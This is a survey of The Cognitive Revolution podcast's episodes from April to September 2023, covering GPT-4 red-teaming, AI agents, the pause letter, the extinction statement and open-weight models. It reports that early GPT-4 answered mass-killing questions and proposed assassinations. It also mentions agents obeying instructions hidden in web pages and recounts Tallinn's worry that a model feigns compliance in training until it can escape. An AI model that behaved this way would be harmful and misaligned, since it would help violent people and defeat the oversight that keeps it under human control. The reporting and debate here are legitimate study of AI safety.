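# The Cognitive Revolution podcast, April to September 2023

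## The podcast, its host and its interviews with AI builders

The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur, and Erik Torenberg, an investor who hosts several other podcasts, started it in February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The episode list in Torenberg and Labenz (2023), *The Cognitive Revolution*, begins on 3 February with Suhail Doshi of Playground AI. By late March the show had reached about 60th place in Apple's ranking of technology podcasts. Labenz conducts most of the interviews. Torenberg joins him for some of them and for the episodes in which they discuss the news.

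In *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, the second episode of The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz described two routes that led him to AI. Around 2007 he read the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argued early on that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Labenz considered the danger improbable, like an asteroid strike, but serious enough that somebody should keep watch. He left that work to people who knew more mathematics and founded Waymark, whose browser-based software lets people make short video commercials. Customers found the software easy to use but got stuck because they didn't know what to put in a video. GPT-3, a language model (a program that writes by predicting text), offered a solution. Labenz, then chief executive, cancelled board meetings and spent six months almost entirely on AI. He eventually promoted a colleague to run the company and continued the AI work himself.

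He wanted the show to explain the technology in detail and to work out where it was heading. He compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and thought comparing it to electricity was too modest. His ideal guest was "already living in the future", meaning someone who was building with the newest tools and had an ambitious plan for one corner of the world. Torenberg's inspiration was Bankless, a podcast that covers the cryptocurrency business and hosts debates about it.

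### Labenz on the GPT-4 red team

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about six months before it released the model on 14 March 2023. It spent part of that time on red-teaming, in which a company asks people to find a model's dangerous or faulty behaviour before release, and Labenz was one of the red teamers. Three days after the launch, Welch and Schneider (2023), in *GPT-4*, introduced him to the ChinaTalk podcast's audience as a GPT-4 red teamer. On 28 March he described the work at length in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, with Torenberg asking the questions.

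Labenz had first gained access to the model through Waymark, which paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for technical support. In late August 2022 he heard that a preview of a new model was coming, and it arrived under a code name. He stayed up for hours giving it tasks that earlier models had failed. It wrote a Waymark script from instructions without examples, and produced opening sentences for children's stories that were each exactly seven words long. Two days later he told OpenAI that the importance of what it had made "cannot be overstated", and he put his other projects aside for two months.

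Most of Labenz's tests restaged conversations he had had with professionals. He told the model that it was a doctor, an immigration lawyer or a car mechanic, and then played himself. In one test he described to a simulated dentist a blob of white material that a real dentist had once stuck to the back of his tooth. The model replied that none of the likely explanations sounded like standard practice. It added that dentists often harden one such material with ultraviolet light, which Labenz then remembered happening. It recommended roughly the removal he had undergone, but with a numbing injection, which his dentist had skipped. The model could process about 8,000 tokens (fragments of words) at once, enough for about 45 minutes of conversation. At the prices OpenAI later set, a session that long cost about a dollar.

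Labenz concluded from dozens of such trials that GPT-4 was "human-level, but not human-like". His evidence that it was human-level was informal, since he chose the cases, played the patient and marked the answers himself. He used only problems he had lived through, because language models invent facts and people outside a field have trouble catching them. This made his marking more reliable but biased the sample toward ordinary problems with known solutions.

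When Labenz called the early model "not human-like", he mainly meant that it had no moral sense. It refused nothing. When the testers asked how to kill the most people possible, it answered, and it kept answering through ten rounds of follow-up questions. Labenz once posed as a man who feared that AI was advancing too fast and had no patience with mild remedies. The model proposed targeted assassination and, when he prompted it further, named targets and gave reasons. He later tried the question about mass killing on older models, which also answered, but in too little detail to help anyone. He blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. He reasoned that applying this method naively produces a model that will do whatever pleases the user. This was his inference, since OpenAI had not told the testers how it trained the model.

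OpenAI also told them little about its safety plans. Labenz sent reports to the staff who ran the programme and to more senior people, and advised the company to do ten times as much safety work as it planned. By the March episode, he thought OpenAI had behaved well. It had held back a finished product for half a year, and the released version refused violent requests. But he had also found new weaknesses in the first week after launch and reported them privately.

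He thought AI had reached a "Goldilocks" level, with GPT-4 able to bring cheap medical and legal advice to almost everyone but too weak to escape human control. For the second claim he relied on tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in Berkeley, which he considered better than his own. He did not know what a much larger model would do and did not want anyone to build one yet. His slogan was "let's enjoy our AI servants before we try for AI scientists". But a model too weak to escape human control can still help a violent person, as the early version of GPT-4 did, so the Goldilocks label fitted only the version produced by months of further work.

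On 11 April the hosts discussed the economy, starting with the prediction of economic transformation that Labenz made after red-teaming. They then discussed a new "Taylorism" of knowledge work (after Frederick Taylor, who broke factory labour into timed steps), programmers a thousand times as productive as today's, and the morale of white-collar workers. The show's website has the notes for this episode under the title of a different interview, *From Poetry to Programming*.

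On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Labenz discussed his red-team work again in an episode that he and Torenberg presented as new context on the board's decision. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with its own podcast, pointed out that he also described dealings with the board, which he had left out of his March account.

### The episodes of April to September 2023

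The show released 54 episodes in these six months, between eight and ten a month. This count includes every dated entry in the listings of Torenberg and Labenz, including bonus episodes and each half of a two-part interview. Episode numbers are unreliable because two September episodes are both numbered 63. Another listing, The Cognitive Revolution (2023) on the hosting service Podpage, omits E32, E40 and E54. It also dates the interview with Michele Catasta of the coding company Replit to 9 August instead of 8 August, and an update on the Hollywood strikes to 13 September instead of 12 September. The show's own website dates some interviews to 1970.

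The table counts each episode once. It lists any recording taken from another podcast as a cross-post, whatever its subject, and any episode without an outside guest as hosts' analysis. It groups the rest by the guest's work, or by subject when the guest has several roles.

| Kind of episode | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of products, models or hardware | 21 | Fixie, Guardrails AI, MultiOn, Replit, Cerebras |
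| Researchers | 8 | Med-PaLM, TinyStories, MEGABYTE |
| Safety, jailbreaks and interpretability | 8 | Jaan Tallinn, Zvi Mowshowitz, Arthur Conmy |
| Hosts' analysis | 8 | GPT-4 and the economy, competitive advantages in AI |
| Cross-posts | 4 | Future of Life Institute Podcast, Latent Space |
| Television writers and AI media figures | 3 | Trey Kollmer, Robert Scoble |
| Investors | 2 | Sarah Guo and Elad Gil |

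Some episodes could be classified differently, but no reasonable sorting would change which group is largest. Three of the four cross-posts deal with AI risk or alignment, so a count by subject alone would give safety 11 episodes. The September episode on AI Town, a simulated town of chatbots, counts as a builder interview because the guests discussed something they had made, although two of the three were partners at an investment firm.

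The hosts said on air that they had business ties to some of the show's sponsors and guests. Torenberg had invested in Omneky, an advertising company that sponsored the early episodes. Labenz advised Athena, which supplies executive assistants and helped pay for an episode in July. Two guests in September came from Waymark.

### Agents and the problem of checking them

The builders' favourite idea that spring was the agent, a language model that runs in a loop. It takes a goal, writes out a next step, carries it out through other software, reads the result and repeats. Labenz had built a crude one while testing GPT-4. He told the model that it could run code, that its memory was limited, and that it could split a goal into parts and hand each part to a fresh copy of itself. The model started working this way immediately. Then he gave it a question about Queen Elizabeth II, who had died after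 the model's training data ended. The program searched the web and fetched a news page that held the answer. Its code then searched the headline for the exact phrase "Queen Elizabeth dies", did not find it, and reported that she was alive. In the last step, the model reviewed the question, the code and the result, and approved the wrong answer. Labenz never solved this problem.

By April 2023 hobbyists were building the same kind of loop in public. The episode *Pausing the AI Revolution* was an interview with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute behind that spring's open letter for a pause in AI training. In it, Labenz recalled that the first version of one such project, BabyAGI, was 105 lines of code. He thought that people who dismissed these agents as useless were mistaken. He argued that an agent's success is easy to judge, because it either books the flight or it doesn't, and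 that developers can train on that signal. His own experiment suggests a limit to this argument. Anybody can check a flight confirmation, but checking whether a person has died requires reading sources correctly, and that check failed in his experiment.

Matt Welsh was the first agent builder to appear on The Cognitive Revolution in this period, on 25 April. He had been a computer science professor at Harvard and an engineer at Google, and his company, Fixie, had just raised $17 million. In the episode *How AI Agents Will Change How We Work*, he traced the idea of agents to Google's paper on LaMDA, an earlier language model, which showed that the right prompts could teach a model to call an outside tool and fetch data. Fixie let developers build agents by connecting a model to a company's data and software and giving it a job. Users summoned an agent by tagging it, as they would a colleague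 in an office chat.

Fixie kept a running log of each conversation that every agent involved could read. In Welsh's example, a user asked for a pie chart of the top ten contributors to a software project. One agent fetched the figures and another drew the chart. If the user then typed only "make a bar graph instead", the agents could find the missing details in the log. Agents could also store facts about a customer for later, and Welsh insisted on keeping each customer's facts separate so that nobody received answers about another customer's order.

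Welsh placed AI products on two scales, one running from tools that work beside a person to tools that finish a job alone, and the other from handling language to automating a process. Jasper, which drafted marketing copy for a user who stayed in charge, was near the first end of both scales, and Fixie was aiming for the other end of both. He gave the example of his own inbox, where about 70 per cent of the email came from people selling things and a human assistant sorted it. He said the models could already do that sorting and lacked only the "appendages" into his systems.

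This was the weak point in Welsh's case. Labenz's program had tools, including a key to Google's search service, and still failed because it made small mistakes and reviewed its own work badly. Access also created risks. Labenz had let a Fixie agent read his calendar but would not authorise one to use his Gmail. He pointed out that an agent may obey instructions hidden in a web page it reads. Welsh conceded that the industry had not solved this. For the time being, he relied on people to check the agents' work. If an agent only drafts an email and its owner reads the draft before sending it, a bad draft does little harm. That is sensible, but it keeps the product in the limited role Fixie was trying to move beyond. Labenz pressed him on security and memory but never asked how often Fixie's agents finished a task.

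When Labenz asked what using a computer would be like in two years, Welsh said six months was the more relevant timeframe. He expected a voice in an earpiece, as in the film *Her*, with access to nearly everything its owner did. This would require a pleasant interface, a single place to hold personal data, and controls that users trusted, which he did not think would be very hard to build. Labenz was more guarded, expecting visible progress by the end of 2023 but declining to guess how the world would respond. On 2 December the guest was Josh Albrecht of Imbue, and Torenberg and Labenz said the topic was how to make agents reason reliably.

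Two other builders were working on the fault that had stopped Labenz. Shreya Rajpal, the guest on 23 May, had created Guardrails AI, a Python library that checks a model's output and corrects it before other software acts on it. Welsh had explained the principle a month earlier. A developer writes rules for an acceptable answer, and the library tests each answer against them. For a weather service, the answer must be about the weather and the temperatures must be plausible for the place. Welsh also saw that these checks could miss errors, since a model that gave Fahrenheit figures as Celsius might still pass. He expected small, cheap models to be used solely to grade the output of larger ones.

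Div Garg's MultiOn, the subject of the 13 July episode, worked inside a web browser, where it could book flights and order food. Torenberg and Labenz billed MultiOn as the world's first personal AI agent. It used a second "critic" model to check whether each task had succeeded. A critic helps only when it catches errors the acting model missed. In Labenz's experiment, the same model wrote and reviewed the code, and it described the faulty code as reasonable. Rajpal's rules have an advantage here because a person writes them in advance, but they can cover only the errors that person foresees.

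### Medicine and television

Labenz's simulated doctor had convinced him that GPT-4 would change medicine, and in May the show ran three episodes on the subject in ten days. The first guest was Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, followed by Neal Khosla, whose company Curai Health used AI to offer cheap primary care online. The third, on 21 May, was Vivek Natarajan, who led Google's work on Med-PaLM, a version of its PaLM language model adapted to medicine. Natarajan returned on 23 August with his colleague Tao Tu to discuss Med-PaLM M, which handled medical images as well as text. Google had trained it on what Torenberg and Labenz called one of the largest medical datasets ever compiled, and the conversation covered the model's "clinically superhuman" abilities and its limits.

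The Google researchers, Natarajan and Tu, made a more modest forecast than Labenz, although their system was more ambitious than the one he used. They hoped that AI would take over repetitive clerical work and leave doctors more time for patients. Labenz, drawing on a general-purpose model and his own medical history, had imagined a good doctor for everybody at a dollar a visit. The forecasts differed partly because of the testing behind them. Natarajan and Tu discussed a long process of validation, whereas Labenz had compared GPT-4 with a few consultations whose outcome he knew. His trials could show that the model often gave the right answer to an ordinary complaint, but not how often it would miss a rare and dangerous one, which a health service would have to know before letting it work alone.

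Nearly all of these guests stood to gain if AI worked, but the television writers Trey Kollmer, Sophia Lear and Garrett Schabb, who appeared on 30 May, did not. They belonged to the Writers Guild of America, which was on strike, partly over AI. Welsh had discussed lost jobs briefly, recalling old photographs of rooms full of accountants doing sums that one spreadsheet now does. He thought that in most cases AI would not put people out of work. In March, Labenz had expected AI to promote equality by making expertise cheap. Cheap expertise benefits the people who buy it, but the three writers sold text, which language models produce more readily than anything else.

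Kollmer returned on 12 September to explain why actors had joined the strike, and also talked about his own experiments with GPT-4. The next episode featured Stephen Parker and Josh Rubin of Waymark, Labenz's company. They had made *The Frost*, a 12-minute film, by animating pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. In October, Kollmer and Labenz recorded two episodes on new AI research.

Labenz liked to end an interview by asking which AI applications the guest enjoyed, apart from the core language models. Tallinn named none, because he had no time to tinker. Labenz told him he was in the majority and that most people were "just using a few things". This was a bad sign for companies building on other firms' models, since the guests were the sort of people who ought to have been their first customers. Welsh thought ChatGPT had succeeded more because of its good interface than because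 of a better model, and that people could have done most of the same things earlier, less comfortably, with GPT-3. Start-ups like his could hope to add a good interface, but OpenAI had now supplied one too. Waymark had met a related problem in 2022. The company had once worked hard to get a model to write a usable video script, and GPT-4 did it from a plain instruction on the first night.

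## The call for a pause and the extinction statement

In late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety standards and study how existing models work. By the end of the month more than 50,000 people had signed, including Elon Musk, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

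### The debate of 4 April

The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, released on 4 April, was a recording Torenberg had made on 31 March for another podcast, Moment of Zen. In it, two founders of AI start-ups opposed the letter: Anton Troynikov, whose company Chroma made a database for AI applications, and Flo Crivello, whose company Lindy made an AI assistant. Only Labenz defended it, drawing on his months of testing GPT-4.

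The two opponents disagreed about the danger itself. Crivello compared it to Russian roulette, where the odds depend on how many bullets are loaded and how often people pull the trigger. As he described Yudkowsky's view, almost any goal gives a highly capable AI reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing that goal. Crivello put the risk to humanity's existence at 5 or 10 per cent. Labenz said about 10 per cent but called it a gut number. Troynikov thought nobody had shown that the models were inherently dangerous.

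Labenz's best argument came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's average error accurately, but it could not predict some specific abilities. One test describes a person who takes a bet at excellent odds and loses, then asks whether taking it was right. Models had been getting worse at this test as they grew larger, judging the bet by its result, until GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. Labenz concluded that nobody could say what the next model would be able to do. Since companies had barely begun to use GPT-4, he thought they would lose little by waiting.

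Crivello accepted the point about unpredictable abilities but still opposed a pause. His strongest objection, which Labenz never answered, was that chipmakers would keep making chips and data centres would keep growing during the pause. When the six months ended, labs would jump straight to where they would have been anyway, with no intermediate models to learn from. If large jumps are what make models unpredictable, such a pause could make the next jump worse.

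Troynikov's best argument was that only the labs that worried about safety would stop, giving the others a six-month gain. He added that researchers learn how to control these systems by working with them as they improve. He also distinguished a dangerous system from a powerful one, arguing that a hostile AI that had taken over every computer in the world would still need electricity, cooling water and spare parts, which people could stop supplying. Crivello replied that robots could do that work once they had better software. Troynikov said robots worked poorly for many reasons besides software, and that industry needs equipment ranging from oil refineries to electron microscopes.

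However, cutting the power wouldn't help with the danger that worried Troynikov most. He feared that the thousands of people who want to commit mass murder but lack the training would get help from a cheap, tireless reasoning machine and do the physical work themselves.

Labenz told Crivello that anyone who saw a 5 to 10 per cent risk should sign. Crivello answered that temporary measures become permanent, as airport security had in America, and that a long pause might end with somebody secretly building the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work) in Russia. He wanted OpenAI to build it first. He now guessed that the risk was one bullet in a thousand chambers, or 0.1 per cent, far below the figure he had given ten minutes earlier. But he also expected the world to take that risk a million times, which would make disaster nearly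 certain unless the first AGI prevented anyone from building a dangerous one, as he hoped it would. He was therefore relying on a friendly AGI to take charge of the world's AI development, a much bigger assumption than that six months of research might be useful.

Labenz had trouble too. When Torenberg pressed him on what would happen after six months, he said he might well decide to wait again, and that this was perhaps the most likely outcome, as Crivello had predicted. Labenz also insisted that he wanted a voluntary pause with no government involvement. That was milder than the letter's proposal, which called on governments to impose a halt if the labs would not agree to one, as he acknowledged in his next episode on the subject.

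Near the end, both opponents said they would be more willing to stop if safety researchers could show what they planned to do with the time. Crivello pointed out that Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for 20 years without a breakthrough. Labenz replied that for most of those years there had been no such systems to study.

### Tallinn's case for six months

Jaan Tallinn could speak for the Future of Life Institute. He had helped create the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays around 2009, and invested in DeepMind and some 180 other companies. Labenz's interview with him came out on 13 April, and the institute also ran it on its own podcast as *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments*.

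Tallinn called the way companies train large models "summon and tame". In the 1980s, programmers wrote rules that anyone could read, based on interviews with experts. Later, people labelled examples and let a program find the pattern. Now a company feeds a model a huge quantity of text, and the model learns whatever helps it predict the next word. The company spends hundreds of millions of dollars on this, then examines the result and tries to make it behave. Tallinn thought the taming worked only while the model was weak. Training selects a model by its behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. In the case that frightened him most, a model realises it is in training and plays along until it can escape.

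The institute drafted the letter quickly after a call on 21 March. This answers Troynikov's suspicion that the timing was too convenient. He had wondered whether the leading companies were using safety to protect their position. The letter called on those companies to pause, but by mid-April they had hardly responded. Tallinn recalled that Altman had approved of its spirit, with reservations. DeepMind had said nothing, and the only response he knew of from Anthropic was a mention in co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter.

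Tallinn and his colleagues wanted to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something, know that others know it, and know that the others know this too. He said many people inside the labs were worried, but each could assume the others were happy to continue. The labs had also said publicly that they might one day need to slow down or coordinate. "But they don't say when," he complained, so the institute proposed that they do so now.

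The drafters added the six-month figure, then removed it, before finally settling on it. Tallinn reasoned that a successful pause would show that pausing is possible. Labs that refused an indefinite pause could always say they would have accepted six months, so a refusal of the shorter request would reveal more. His reasoning had little to do with how much research could be done in half a year.

No leading lab announced a pause. By Tallinn's reasoning, this was informative because the labs had turned down a very small request. Their refusal is weaker evidence about what a government could enforce, because each company had reason to fear that its rivals would continue. The American government's 2026 ban on Anthropic's Fable model comes closer to testing government enforcement. In *Why I’m Happy the Government Banned Fable*, Shapira argued that the ban proved AI can be paused, and that this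 mattered far more than the government's reasons, which he thought foolish. But a ban on one company's finished model is easier to enforce than an agreement among several companies not to train the next one.

Tallinn was less persuasive about what the labs should do during the six months, which Crivello and Troynikov had wanted to know. He mentioned mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, and a list of 200 open problems in the field. He also liked the Alignment Research Center's tests of what a model is capable of doing, and hoped that labs would run such tests at every stage of training. Labenz asked twice what would make him comfortable with ending the pause. Tallinn said that the risk need not fall to zero, but he did not say what level of risk or what test result would be enough.

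Tallinn thought China was not racing nearly as hard as the American labs were racing each other, and that its government would not tolerate an uncontrollable machine on its territory. He said, only half joking, that a Chinese executive who released one might disappear. Labenz agreed, citing the government's harsh limits on video games and online tutoring. Tallinn didn't claim this would last beyond about two years, after which he thought the world would need international agreements on computing power like those on nuclear material.

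Tallinn took the nuclear comparison further. Enriching uranium uses enough energy for other governments to notice, but the enriched material is much harder to track. Training a large model likewise takes a conspicuous amount of computing power, and only a few organisations could afford it, so he wanted governments to intervene at that stage. The comparison fits training well but not what follows, because a thief can make unlimited copies of a stolen model but not of stolen uranium. Tallinn also expected the barrier to fall, citing Yudkowsky's joke that the intelligence needed to destroy the world drops by a point or two every couple of years.

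Tallinn was an investor in Anthropic and an observer on its board. He said he invested in such companies to gain influence and kept his stakes small to avoid speeding them up. Labenz asked about a leaked document in which Anthropic reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion and predicted that companies left behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn would not confirm it, but said that if it was accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

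He nevertheless took Anthropic's reasoning seriously. The company held that researchers can learn to control advanced models only by working on them, because new abilities appear at each size. But every new model also carried some risk of killing everyone, and he didn't think anybody had worked out how to weigh that risk against the benefit to safety research. He found Anthropic more concerned about safety than DeepMind but said this did not justify the risk. Labenz suggested that if none of the labs built the next model, none would need it for safety research. This was the argument for a joint pause, and it gave no company a reason to stop alone.

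### The arithmetic of Tallinn's estimate

Tallinn put the chance of a disaster that ends all life at between 1 and 50 per cent for each new generation of models, meaning each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. He summarised the range by its geometric mean, about 7 per cent. He said the world could probably manage five or six more such increases, and by then people would be "more likely dead than not".

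This doesn't follow from 7 per cent. If each run carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 7 per cent, that comes to about 35 per cent after six runs.

| Risk per run | After five runs | After six runs | Runs needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Tallinn's lowest figure) | 5% | 6% | 69 |
| 7% (geometric mean) | 30% | 35% | 10 |
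| 12.5% | 49% | 55% | 6 |
| 25.5% (arithmetic mean) | 77% | 83% | 3 |
| 50% (Tallinn's highest figure) | 97% | 98% | 2 |

The cumulative risk would reach even odds after five or six runs only if each run carried a risk of roughly 11 to 13 per cent, or if the risk grew from one generation to the next. Tallinn mentioned no such growth. Just before giving the 7 per cent figure, he said only that labs were multiplying their computing power by ten every six to 18 months and would eventually run out of hardware. At that pace, five or six tenfold increases would take between two and a half and nine years.

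The choice of average explains much of the gap. A geometric mean treats the step from 1 to 7 per cent as equal to the step from 7 to 50, because both multiply the risk by about seven. It is a reasonable midpoint for a guess that spans a wide range, but it gives the high figures little weight. If the true risk is equally likely to be 1 or 50 per cent, the chance of disaster on the next run is 25.5 per cent, which is the arithmetic mean.

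A middle assumption, that the risk is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 50 per cent, comes close to Tallinn's conclusion. The average risk is then about 12.5 per cent, and the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent on the sixth run. This holds only if each generation's risk is drawn separately from the range. If one unknown figure applies to every run, the cumulative risk after six is about 43 per cent. Tallinn did not make these calculations on air, and his pessimism probably came before the arithmetic. Earlier in the interview he had said, as a "fairly confident prediction", that everyone would die if the world could not constrain these experiments, which is inconsistent with believing in a constant 7 per cent risk.

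The range was a guess, and survival so far does little to test it. When Labenz asked whether the world had just come through a 7 per cent risk with GPT-4, Tallinn admitted he wanted to say no, but concluded that nobody could reasonably have put the risk below 1 per cent beforehand. If each run carried a 7 per cent risk, the world would still have about an 80 per cent chance of coming through three unharmed.

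Asked how many organisations would be able to train a GPT-5-class model in two years, Tallinn said between 10 and 100, probably closer to 10. In the debate, Labenz had thought that perhaps five could exceed GPT-4 within six months. Tallinn's forecast came due in April 2025, but it can't be scored without an agreed threshold and a count of the organisations that had trained such models by then. Neither he nor Labenz said how much computing power counted as GPT-5 class. A count of ten could confirm his forecast, but a lower one wouldn't refute it, because a company with the money and chips to train such a model may decide not to.

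### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority alongside ...". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of the three leading labs: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) put the total at more than 350. The center confirmed each name by email or personal contact. Signatures on the pause letter had been checked less carefully, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had to deny signing it.

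LeCun did not sign the extinction statement either, and neither did Meta's leaders. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Marcus had not signed, although he had backed the pause and had just asked the Senate for more regulation.

The centre wanted the statement to create common knowledge, as Tallinn had wanted the pause letter to do. Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, thought it had succeeded. In ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he said the statement showed it was "commonly accepted that the threats from AI are real". That was too strong while Meta's leaders refused to sign, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed, so nobody could say after 30 May that they dismissed the danger. The statement was easy for them to sign because it named a priority without specifying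 an action or date, whereas the pause letter had asked their companies to stop a particular activity at once. Tallinn signed the statement even though his complaint about the missing "when" applied fully to it.

Several signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) had a connection with The Cognitive Revolution. By 31 May the list included Tallinn and Leahy, whose interview with the Future of Life Institute's podcast the show had rebroadcast on 19 May. It also included Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, a company known for its image generator, who had signed the pause letter too. The center's later version of the list adds Andreas Stuhlmüller of the research lab Ought, a guest on 6 April.

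The pause letter had been the subject of two episodes within about two weeks, but the show's listings for June to September include no episode devoted to the extinction statement. On the day the statement was released, the show put out its interview with the striking television writers, and two days later Labenz and Torenberg discussed which AI companies had lasting advantages over their competitors. Mostaque appeared two weeks after the statement, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures’ Sam Lessin Discuss Investing* (2023), which was billed as a discussion of whether AI was a good investment for venture capital. Some episodes may have mentioned the statement in passing without this appearing in their titles or summaries, most likely the 11 July interview with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the AI safety debates. One possible reason for the difference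 is that the letter contained a proposal guests could debate, rather than just a statement to agree with.

In 2026 prominent people in AI again addressed the speed of AI development, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe*, Wright and Holly Elmore discussed whether the letter had asked for too little. By early December, Congress had not passed any law limiting the pace of AI development.

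## The argument over openly released models

A pause among the leading labs would not have affected models that people had already downloaded. In 2023 the public got its first capable language models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model without the developer's permission. The podcast's hosts and guests argued about whether OpenAI and Google could keep a commercial lead over models that were free to download. They spent less time on the danger of releasing weights, which a developer cannot take back.

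### From LLaMA to Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the code but not the weights, which somebody leaked within a week or so. The licence ruled out commercial use, but people experimented anyway. By 12 March a programmer had LLaMA working, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hand-sized hobbyist computer. A day later Stanford University released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and by 18 March LLaMA ran at a practical speed on a MacBook.

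This chronology comes from an internal Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (2023) on 4 May. Fortune (2023) identified the author as an engineer called Sernau. A moat, in the investor Warren Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. Sernau thought Google and OpenAI had none and that open-source developers were "lapping us".

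Sernau's argument relied on cheap fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a correction to each large table of them, stored as the product of two thin tables. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, two tables eight numbers wide need about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training a correction cost about $100 and usually took less than a day, and other people could add their own on top. Sernau expected these improvements to accumulate until small models overtook the large ones. He thought nobody would then pay for a restricted Google model, so he wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and benefit from what outsiders built, as it had with Android.

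The evidence didn't support such a strong conclusion. Sernau wrote that people could not tell ChatGPT from Koala, a chatbot that the University of California, Berkeley had trained for $100. In the test he cited, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time, a figure that counts every tie in Koala's favour. He made no comparisons with GPT-4, which was already out. Patel and Ahmad themselves disagreed with the memo.

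In July Meta released Llama 2 and its weights under a licence that let most companies use the model commercially. Companies with more than 700 million users needed separate permission. In the 2 August episode, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta*, Labenz mentioned this limit when he said that Google could not take direct advantage of the model.

### The closed labs' advantages

Labenz had answered the memo on 1 June, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Where Are the Moats in AI?*, with Torenberg asking most of the questions. He expected AI to develop like cloud computing, where a few large companies have about half the market and many smaller suppliers share the rest. He estimated that open models were 18 months to two years behind the models OpenAI was selling.

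Labenz listed nine advantages for OpenAI. Computing power was one of the strongest, because even Google, after a decade of heavy investment, had reportedly begun to ration it. OpenAI also collected more conversations than anybody else and by default trained on those of free ChatGPT users. He thought this feedback was hard to replace, and pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Its testers had reported hostile behaviour in a company forum months before the launch, but Microsoft had not fixed it. Another advantage was distribution, through customers such as Morgan Stanley, Shopify and Zoom, and a partnership with the consulting firm Bain.

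Talent was a less secure advantage. Labenz repeated a story that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had asked his head of research how OpenAI had done so much with a couple of hundred people. But Sernau had pointed out that researchers regularly left Google and took what they knew with them, and OpenAI's staff could leave too.

Having GPT-4 gave OpenAI an advantage, because the company could use it to clean training data and study other models. Labenz imagined a rule requiring very clean data, which only a company with such a model could afford to follow. OpenAI's terms also barred customers from training competing models on its models' output, which many open-source developers were doing.

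He put network effects last, because a customer could switch from OpenAI to a competitor by changing about one line of code. He thought customers stayed for a good product at a low price. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, cost $2 per million tokens. A competitor charging the same would have to process 100 billion tokens to bring in $200,000, roughly one engineer's salary. This makes OpenAI hard to undercut, but a moat in Buffett's sense protects profits as well as market share, and the argument doesn't show that OpenAI could make much money at that price.

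Labenz also thought that open-source enthusiasts "really overestimate the corporate appetite for large language model adventure". If a chatbot embarrassed a company, the manager responsible would want to be able to say he had chosen the industry standard. At Athena, the assistant company he advised, staff used GPT-4 to turn a 90-minute client call into a written profile, which had once taken four hours. The model cost so little compared with the staff's time that they never considered an open one.

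He made exceptions for narrow tasks and for products that generate far more text than anyone uses. His own company, Waymark, could probably have moved to an open model, because its scripts always followed the same structure and a malfunction would only produce an error message. But Waymark, like the other builders who depended on OpenAI, had no pressing reason to switch.

### Mostaque and Lessin on who would make money

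Mostaque's company, Stability AI, had openly released its image generator, Stable Diffusion. He debated Sam Lessin, an investor at Slow Ventures and a former Facebook executive, in the episode *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures’ Sam Lessin Debate Investing*, released on 13 June. Lessin believed that AI would make established companies richer, since they already had the customers and the data. His reply to founders who wanted to build the Adobe of AI was that "Adobe is going to be the Adobe of AI". He thought free models wouldn't change this, because a product is worth less when everybody can make it cheaply. He also expected websites to restrict access to their data once AI companies could use it without sending them visitors, which would help companies that already had their own data.

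Mostaque agreed that distribution and data mattered most but looked for markets that no big company had filled. He named education and health care, especially in poorer countries, where there were too few teachers and therapists. He planned to build open models, adapt them to private or national data, and take a share of what cloud companies and consultants earned from them. Lessin objected that nobody made money on open models alone. An example Mostaque gave supports Lessin's objection. In December 2022, four of the ten most popular apps in the App Store ran on Stable Diffusion, but all four later dropped off the list.

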